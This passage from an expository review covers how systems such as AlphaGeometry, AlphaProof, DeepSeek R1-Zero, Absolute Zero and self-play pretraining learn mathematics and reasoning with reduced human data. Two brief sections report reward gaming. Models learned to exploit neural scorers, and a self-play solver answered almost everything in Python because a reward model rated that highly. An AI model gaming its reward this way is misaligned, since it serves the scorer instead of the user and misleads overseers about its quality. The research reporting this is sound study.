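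The first row is a less fair comparison because, as in Go, the imitator got no practice. The 3.6-point gap could also be partly due to chance. Each training run used more than 25 years of processor time, so the runs could not be repeated many times.

This prover still depended heavily on people for its theorem statements. People had added each theorem to the library because it was useful, and the prover could use all the earlier theorems as premises. This gave it lemmas that Minimo lacked, which probably explains much of the difference in the level of mathematics the two systems reached.

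### AlphaGeometry and the programs that followed it

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry generated its own theorems as well as its own proofs. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) chose geometry for *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* partly because very few human geometry proofs exist in a form a machine can check.

Hard geometry problems often need an auxiliary construction, which is a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, we can add the midpoint of the base and divide the triangle into two matching halves. A deduction engine, a program that applies hand-written rules until nothing new follows, can easily finish the proof from there. But it never adds the midpoint itself, because its rules only derive facts about points that are already there.

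AlphaGeometry learned to suggest constructions from examples that it made as follows:

1. A program draws a random diagram.
2. The deduction engine derives every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program traces the derivation backwards and discards any part of the diagram that the proof didn't use.
4. Some of the remaining points may be necessary for the proof but not for stating the fact. The program moves these points from the problem into the proof, where they become auxiliary constructions.

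If a random diagram contained a triangle and the midpoint of its base, and the engine used the midpoint to prove something about the triangle alone, the midpoint became an auxiliary construction, an extra object added as part of the solution. DeepMind generated nearly a billion diagrams and obtained about 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of which needed an auxiliary construction. It then trained a language model from scratch on these examples, with no human text. When the deduction engine gets stuck on a new problem, the model suggests a construction and the engine tries again.

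AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Its deduction engine solved 14 without any constructions, and the system solved the other 11 using constructions suggested by the language model.

Later work showed that even this much learning wasn't necessary. In 2024 researchers combined deduction rules with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the same 30 problems without a neural network, using only a laptop. HAGeo, a 2025 program also without a neural network, solved 28 by using hand-written rules of thumb to choose constructions. Its developers found that even adding points at random reached the level of a silver medallist.

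DeepMind also compared two language models of equal size while developing AlphaGeometry 2, one pretrained on mathematical text and the other trained from scratch. The pretrained model began with a lower prediction error, but the other caught up after about 200 billion tokens of synthetic geometry. Pretraining saved a limited amount of training, as starting from human games would probably have done for AlphaGo Zero.

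Geometry is therefore the strongest example in mathematics of doing without human data, but it is unusual. A fairly short list of deduction rules covers most olympiad geometry problems, and people had spent decades refining those rules. Nobody has written a comparable deduction engine for number theory or combinatorics.

### AlphaTensor: an algorithm as a winning game

Some mathematical problems can be turned into games with an exact score. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice lets you multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that searches for such shortcuts.

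The game begins with a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers that records which products of entries go into the answer. On each turn the player chooses three lists of numbers, **u**, **v** and **w**, which together define one multiplication. **u** gives the mixture of entries to take from the first matrix, **v** the mixture from the second, and **w** the places in the answer where the product belongs. The program subtracts the effect of that multiplication from the tensor. If only zeros remain, the moves form a correct method, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications. The player loses one point per move, so the shortest method scores best.

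AlphaTensor plays this game with a network and a tree search in the style of AlphaZero. It generates extra practice problems by choosing random moves and adding up their effects, which produces a tensor with a known solution. Like AlphaGeometry, it can generate any number of solved problems by starting from the answer.

The number of possible moves is enormous, and Fawzi and colleagues note that nobody knows the best method even for 3 × 3 matrices. AlphaTensor found a method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Strassen's method uses 49, and nobody had improved on it for this case in more than 50 years.

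AlphaTensor made a real discovery without learning from human examples, though people chose the question and worked out how to score the answers. A system that uses human text has since surpassed one of its results. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer programs, found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where AlphaTensor had not beaten 49. The two systems differ in too many ways for this to show that human text caused the improvement.

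### AlphaProof, stage by stage

AlphaProof attempts a far wider range of mathematics than AlphaTensor, and it uses much more human material. DeepMind trained it in these stages:

1. **Pretraining.** A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict code and mathematical text, going through 300 billion tokens about 50 times.
2. **Human proofs.** The network then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean.
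3. **Translating human problems.** People have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean. DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate them, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. It turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many different translations of each.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a tree search guided by its network, and learned from every proof that Lean accepted.
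5. **Extra training on each test problem.** For a hard problem, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants, and AlphaProof practised on those before trying the original again.

The translations were often wrong. Before the 2024 IMO, the translator got only 60% of a sample of IMO problems right in a single attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, so it provides practice. DeepMind used more computing to translate human problems into a usable form (about 100,000 days on a TPU, Google's specialized AI chip) than for the reinforcement learning that taught AlphaProof to solve them (about 80,000 TPU-days).

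In the reinforcement learning stage, AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that need three and seven more steps, the penalty for those steps is seven, the length of the longer branch, instead of ten. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The training program more often selects problems that AlphaProof has solved on some attempts but not others, much as Minimo is designed to produce conjectures that are hard but provable.

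The last stage relies on a recognizably human way of thinking. Hubert and colleagues gave Gemini 791 examples of how to vary a problem. The examples follow advice like that in George Pólya's *How to Solve It*: simplify the problem, generalize it, look for an analogy, or propose a lemma. More computing at this stage made a large difference.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems (a US university competition) |
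|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training for 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training for 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It needed two or three days of extra training on each problem it solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved many of the wrong ones before looking for a full proof.

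AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, it also did much worse in combinatorics (20.3%) than in number theory (75.7%) or algebra (72.6%). The translator was weakest in combinatorics too, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to practise on. If so, its strengths depended partly on which human problems DeepMind could translate. But combinatorics could simply be harder to learn.

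Human contributions to AlphaProof include the pretraining text, the Mathlib proofs, the original problems, and the examples of translations and variants. AlphaProof itself found nearly all the proofs it trained on, although one-tenth of each training batch came from Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an essential foundation, but they don't report testing a version without it or one without the Mathlib proofs. They also leave open how an AI system could acquire mathematical taste, which AlphaProof didn't need because people had chosen all the problems.

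### The position in late 2026

General language models have since moved beyond competition problems to open research problems. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that one of its unreleased models disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, and then presents ten more results on long-standing problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. The ten results came from an unreleased version of Astra, the model family that OpenAI launched in September as GPT-6 Astra.

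On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model wrote them during an evaluation that OpenAI had expanded after its existing mathematics benchmarks became too easy to measure further progress. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. If most of the results hold up, they far exceed those of any earlier AI system in both range and difficulty.

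Checking has been slow. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

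A valid Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the written argument published with it. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and published a Lean proof with the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is probably sound, and Hansen thinks it does solve the problem.

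The dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is about the statement that was proved. OpenAI said in October that it had proved that the theory exists, which is part of another million-dollar prize problem, and the physicists reviewing the work later released its Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the prize rules explicitly exclude this weak kind of existence proof. If the objection is right, Lean has verified a true theorem, but not the one people wanted. Judging the objection requires someone who understands the physics and the original question.

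### How much these models owe to human text

OpenAI has not named the model behind the 722 manuscripts or published the prompts it used, and press accounts of the release do not describe the model's training data. For earlier models such as GPT-5, OpenAI listed public internet text, licensed data and material from users and trainers as training data. A model that writes research papers in English and cites the literature was almost certainly trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

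Some of the results also draw on particular human ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had found existing solutions in papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. According to Infobae, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes have alleged that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

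The new results are still more than copying, because a Lean proof of an open problem is new even if it combines known ideas. Training on human text may also give a model some of the sense Minimo lacked of which questions are worth asking. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own problems, because the questions seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a model trained on human text has learned to pose questions that specialists consider worthwhile, whereas Minimo's hardest question in group theory was a pointless equation.

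No published system trained without human text comes near these results across mathematics as a whole. AlphaGeometry and AlphaTensor reached a high level only in narrow areas for which people had built a suitable engine or game. But the gap probably overstates the value of human text, because it also reflects a huge difference in computing power. Nobody has published an attempt to train a system that learns from axioms and can save lemmas using anything close to AlphaProof's computing power.

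## Training experiments on language models with less human data

Researchers have trained language models with progressively less human data, leaving out first the worked solutions that people write as examples, then the problems that people set, and finally human text itself. The more they left out, the smaller the models and the easier the tests have been.

### Training without worked solutions

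Developers used to teach models to reason mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model imitates worked solutions from people or from a stronger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). They add in an appendix to the online version (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) that the solutions people write down often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a learner needs to see.

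DeepSeek started from its 671-billion-parameter V3 base model, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained the model by repeating three steps.

1. The model receives a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. It makes 16 separate attempts at each question.
2. A program scores every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning in the right place, but none for reasoning in any particular way.
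3. Each attempt's reward r becomes an advantage A, which measures how much better it did than the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each of those has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one has about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this training can help.

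The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, much as piKL penalized Diplomacy programs for moving away from human play. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to human text for long. DeepSeek also did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks.

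The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. *DeepSeek-R1* originally reported that R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. When Guo and colleagues published the paper in *Nature* in September 2025, they gave the final figure as 77.9%. The *Nature* version says performance jumped after step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. The earlier figure may come from before that jump. Taking the most common answer from many attempts gave 86.7% accuracy in both versions.

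During training, R1-Zero's attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its steps and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started the problem again. It was given no examples of this behavior after pretraining, though the internet contains plenty of such writing.

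### What it cost to make the reasoning readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Guo and colleagues attribute the switching to the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero was therefore mixing two human languages, not inventing the new medium of thought that Silver and Sutton expect from self-taught systems. The studies of human understanding address whether later models have moved further from readable language.

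To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of solutions in a readable, conversational style, including some by R1-Zero that human annotators had tidied up. The company trained the base model to imitate these solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language. Further rounds of both kinds of training produced the finished model, R1.

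| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating readable solutions | After reinforcement learning on top | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

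The third column is a better comparison with R1-Zero than the second, because the model in the second column had not yet done any reinforcement learning of its own. The drop from 77.9% to 59.0% on AIME therefore overstates how much readability lowers the score. In the third column, starting from readable solutions lowered the AIME score by four points, about one problem out of 30, and the Chinese olympiad score by 14 points, but raised the programming score by 13.5 points. The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME but still did worse on the Chinese olympiad.

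These results give DeepSeek's hypothesis some support in mathematics and none in programming. They are not a clean test, because the readable solutions came partly from a machine and the language reward changed at the same time. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek found that the language reward alone slightly lowered performance. A clean test would apply identical reinforcement learning to two copies of the same base model, only one of which had first learned to imitate human solutions.

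Training the base model to imitate a few thousand solutions raised its AIME score from about 16% to 59% (second column). A model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from so few examples, so the base model probably had most of the ability already.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

DeepSeek's researchers lean towards the second answer. They write in *DeepSeek-R1* that the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many written-out chains of reasoning. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. This training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Only the last stage of R1-Zero's training used no human reasoning examples.

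In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

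An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training makes it much more reliable but narrower, so that it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% on average and the trained model 60%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves six, but the base model solves nearly all ten, because its chance of failing a problem 100 times in a row is only 0.6%.

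There are two reasons not to conclude that reinforcement learning adds nothing. First, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. A stricter comparison would count an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. Second, the measure counts even one success in a million attempts as an ability the model already has. In the earlier example of a task with 20 steps, better choices at each step raised the success rate from one in a million to one in eight. Someone who needs the answer and can't check a million attempts would reasonably call that a new ability.

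Longer training may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve some problems that its base model got wrong in every attempt.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning improves some base models much more than others. It compares one of Alibaba's Qwen models with a Llama model of the same size from Meta on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped Qwen far more. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that showed these habits, reinforcement learning then improved it about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples reached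 wrong answers, so Llama had lacked the habits rather than the solutions.

The experiment is strong evidence for the value of a prior, because changing the model's habits changed how much it learned afterwards. The habits are recognizably human, and a base model can pick them up from people's writing. But the experiment does not show that they can come only from human text, since search programs also backtrack.

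DeepSeek's results with smaller models also suggest that the starting point matters a lot. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and another to imitate R1's solutions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the first copy scored 47.0% on AIME and the second 72.6%. The smaller model could evidently use better ways of reasoning once it saw them, but did not find them in the reinforcement learning it got.

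In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained networks similar to MuZero to play board games against themselves. At each position, the network ran 50 simulations and recorded its preferred move, an alternative, and a likely reply from the opponent. A program replayed these moves, discarded records containing illegal ones, and turned the rest into written explanations of why one move was better than another. Language models then learned from these explanations and from simple questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

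One Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6 after this board-game training, which contained no mathematics problems. The games can't have taught it algebra, but they might have taught it to compare options carefully, or just to use mathematics it already knew in the form the tests require. Molfetta and colleagues also report that the size of the gain depended on the starting model, as Gandhi and colleagues' result would predict.

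The evidence so far suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make a model's existing abilities more reliable. If so, R1-Zero is a poor example of reasoning learned without people, because it would have learned most of its reasoning ability from human text before the reinforcement learning began. OpenAI's 2026 proofs can't settle the question, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the models that produced them.

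### Letting the model set its own problems

R1-Zero was still trained on a fixed collection of questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that collection too. Its system uses one language model as both a proposer, which sets programming puzzles, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing.

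Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. With the input 3, 1, 3, its output is 1, 3.

- In a deduction puzzle, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In an abduction puzzle, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In an induction puzzle, it sees examples of inputs and outputs and writes a program that fits them.

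The Python interpreter runs the program to find the correct output, and later checks the solver's answer. The proposer sees a few of its earlier puzzles and has to write something different. Its reward depends on s, the proportion of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and 0 if it always does one or the other

The formula gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the solver gets right one time in eight earns a reward of 0.875, compared with 0.125 for one it gets right seven times in eight. In practice, a puzzle that the solver rarely gets right will often earn no reward, because all the sampled attempts will fail.

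Training on these puzzles raised the average mathematics score of a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 points, and that of a version specialized in code by 15.2 points. The code version started 3.6 points behind the general one and finished 0.7 points ahead. Models trained on human programming problems improved by only 0.65 points in mathematics. The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher, averaged over mathematics and programming, than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

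This suggests that such training doesn't need human-written problems, at least when a program can check the answers. But the gains depended on what the model had already read. The two Qwen models did the same kind of practice, and the one that had seen more code gained more. Larger models also gained more, with the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter code versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. The practice therefore seems to build on pretraining rather than replace it. If it were a replacement, we might expect the weaker models to gain most, since they had the most left to learn.

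### Self-set problems without a clear right answer

Python can't check an essay or a piece of advice, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. A challenger is trained to write requests whose answers will score low, and a solver is trained to write answers that score high. The same Llama model, which has 3 billion parameters and which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, serves as both.

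Another language model compared the trained versions' answers with the original Llama's. The self-play version won 40.6% of its comparisons, and a version trained on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. Ties were common, so the original would have won about a third of comparisons with itself. The requests the model set itself were about as useful as the existing ones, though both produced only a modest improvement.

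The challenger sometimes made its requests harder in ways that were not sensible. After 1,000 rounds, it asked for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. Minimo had a similar problem, making its conjectures harder by making them longer. In some runs, the solver learned to answer almost everything in Python code because the reward model gave such answers high scores. Kuba and colleagues reduced this by also having the original Llama rate the quality of each exchange. One of its criteria was whether the user would probably like the answer, so the fix relied on Llama's existing model of humans.

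Another successor, R-Zero, has no outside check on its answers and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As with the chess models, relying on the majority answer reinforces any error that most attempts share.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, object to fixed judges for a different reason. Once the solver can satisfy the judge, it has nothing left to learn from it. Their system therefore trains the judge too, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, since only the solver is trained to answer. In others, an answer the system built by splitting the task into parts should beat one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

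J-Zero scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the alternative on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on tasks without them. It was still improving after ten rounds, while R-Zero and another system, G-Zero, got worse after two. This is good evidence that a judge that keeps learning can delay the point at which self-play stops helping. But neither rule for ranking answers is guaranteed to be right, because a challenger and solver that start from the same model will be about equally good at first, and splitting up a simple question could make the answer worse.

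"Zero data" in these papers means no further human data after pretraining.

| System | Source of practice problems | Judge of the answers | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | An existing collection | Known answers and code tests | DeepSeek-V3 base model |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Python | Pretrained Qwen and Llama models |
| Language Self-Play | The model itself | A fixed reward model, plus ratings from the original Llama | A Llama model already trained to follow instructions |
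| J-Zero | The model itself | A reward model that continues to learn | Mainly Qwen base models |

Unlike Minimo, which started without training on any text, all of these systems started with a model trained on an enormous amount of human text. The proposer in Absolute Zero had already learned Python and been trained on many puzzles, and Kuba and colleagues' challenger had already learned what a request looks like.

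### Pretraining without human text

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the text, as Minimo did. They began with two small networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict what those programs print.

The programs use a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. This language can in principle express anything a computer can compute. Every sequence of instructions is a valid program, so the generator can't make syntax errors, even at the start. The programs output strings of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), which is also how computers store text, pictures and sound. The learner trains exactly as an ordinary language model does.

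The difficult part is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. They chose a measure of whether a new output continues what the learner has already been learning:

reward = |∇L · PΔθ|

∇L is the gradient, the change in the learner's weights that would most quickly alter its error on this output. Δθ is how far the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far, and P adjusts each weight for its usual step size. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

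Suppose the learner has only two weights and recent training has changed only the first, so that PΔθ is (1, 0). A useful new pattern might have a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), which scores 0.5. Random bytes might have a gradient of (0, 0.6), which scores 0 despite being large. A pattern the learner has already mastered might have a gradient of (0.01, 0), which scores 0.01.

The generator is also penalized for moving away from a fixed prior in which each extra symbol makes a program 19 times less likely. This deliberately builds in the preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues found in ordinary neural networks.

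Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27. When Cowsik and colleagues instead drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior, they found simple arithmetic sequences but none of the others. A learner trained on programs from the fixed prior also improved much more slowly. A prior that could express every possible pattern was therefore of little use without a way to find the patterns worth learning, which self-play provided here.

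### Transfer to human text, pictures and sound

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on data it had never trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, music, computer code and DNA. Its predictions kept improving as self-play went on. They describe the improvement with this formula:

L = E + A / C^α

L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computing, and E is a floor that more computing can't lower. For web text, the exponent α was 0.123, which means that ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values for models that train directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For code, α was about 0.11 with self-play, compared with a published value of 0.17.

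The formula in this comparison describes only how fast a model approaches its floor, and that floor is higher for a model that has never seen English. Two models can therefore improve at the same rate while one remains far worse.

The learner could also pick up some simple tasks from examples in its input, with no further training. Given enough examples, it almost always reversed strings correctly and recalled which items were paired. On addition, it first repeated numbers it had seen. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and after about eight it began to get the upper half right.

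Human data played a small part in these experiments. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. They never trained the networks on either, so they consider the influence of this data limited. People also designed the reward after trying several alternatives.

Other researchers have tried simpler sources of artificial data. In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that networks first trained on music, code or artificial languages later predicted human language better. Of these sources, only the artificial languages were not human records. Hu and colleagues reported in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) that training on formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, helped a model learn English from less text. Lee and colleagues (2026) used neural cellular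 automata, grids in which a small network updates every cell according to its neighbours. Peter Bloem (2025) used the output of random computations. Cowsik and colleagues report that Bloem's models predicted unfamiliar real data better as they grew larger, and that this kind of pretraining could speed up later training on real data.

Cowsik and colleagues also compared self-play with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sequences out of nested phrases, roughly as sentences are built. Models prepared with the grammar did better on text and code, while models prepared with self-play did better on pictures, music and speech. So a prior that people designed to resemble language helped with language and was less useful elsewhere, as we would expect from Wolpert's theorems.

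The practical benefit is modest so far. Self-play before ordinary training reduced the real audio a model needed from 496 million tokens to 320 million, and the picture data from 588 million to 421 million. Most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. These figures also exclude the self-play itself, for which Cowsik and colleagues allowed up to 34 billion tokens. One self-taught model can be the starting point for many others, so the self-play would not have to be repeated for each, but at this scale collecting more real data is still far cheaper.

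### What a model without human text cannot know

The largest networks in these experiments had fewer than 25 million parameters, making them more than 25,000 times smaller than the model behind R1-Zero. Nobody knows whether the gains will continue at larger sizes. But one limit doesn't depend on size. Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model can learn into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. They add a term for each to a standard formula for prediction error:

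L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u the amount of universal structure. C is now a constant instead of the amount of computing. Self-play can keep increasing D_u, but D_c stays fixed, so the part of the error that depends on D_c never shrinks. A model can't learn from practice with programs that water boils at 100°C at sea level or that the English word for it is "water". It has to get such facts from records or from contact with the world.

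The proposed formula fits the results, but Cowsik and colleagues have not tested it separately. Still, the basic distinction seems right, and it explains why self-taught systems have done best in games and mathematics, where the rules contain nearly everything there is to know. Cowsik and colleagues do not suggest replacing natural data. They started from random weights to keep the experiment clean, and they think self-play may be more useful for a model that has already learned from people.

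These experiments tested prediction and a few small tasks, not the kind of reasoning that AIME requires. A network pretrained in this way could not read an AIME problem, but it could attempt problems in a formal language, as Minimo did, and a verifier could reward it for solving them. Using R1-Zero's method to train both this network and one of the same size pretrained on human text would show how much of R1-Zero's improvement depended on human text.

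## Tests for human reasoning errors in language models

Human text can teach a model useful habits, such as checking its work, but it also contains many human mistakes. Psychologists have collected questions that most people get wrong in the same way. Researchers can give these questions to language models to test Silver and Sutton's claim that a system trained on human thought inherits human errors.

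### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Consider this argument:

- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
- Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true. Assuming canines exist, any canine would be a cat by the first premise and a dog by the second, so at least one dog would be a cat. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false.

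By contrast, the argument "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow, since neither premise connects dogs with canines. People tend to accept arguments like this one and reject arguments like the first. Psychologists call this a content effect, because what a problem is about changes how well people judge its logic.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and five language models, including versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on the same newly written problems. On easy inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both groups were mostly right whether or not the answer was believable. On arguments like the ones above, people and all five models did better when the believable answer was also the logical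 one.

The third test was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule you must turn over the D and the 7, since only a D paired with some other number would break it. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better with a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The models also did better with realistic rules, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the five.

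The models resembled people in more than accuracy. On the first two tasks, they were less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer. On the card task, however, they chose the D and the 3 less often than people did, and more often chose cards like the F, which can't test the rule.

### What writing out the reasoning changes

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the content effect in newer models, some of which had been through training to produce long reasoning traces. Their measure is

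CE = ½ [(A₁ − A₂) + (A₃ − A₄)]

where A₁ and A₂ are a model's accuracy on valid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and A₃ and A₄ are its accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable and believable conclusions. A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference, and 1 means that it decides every answer.

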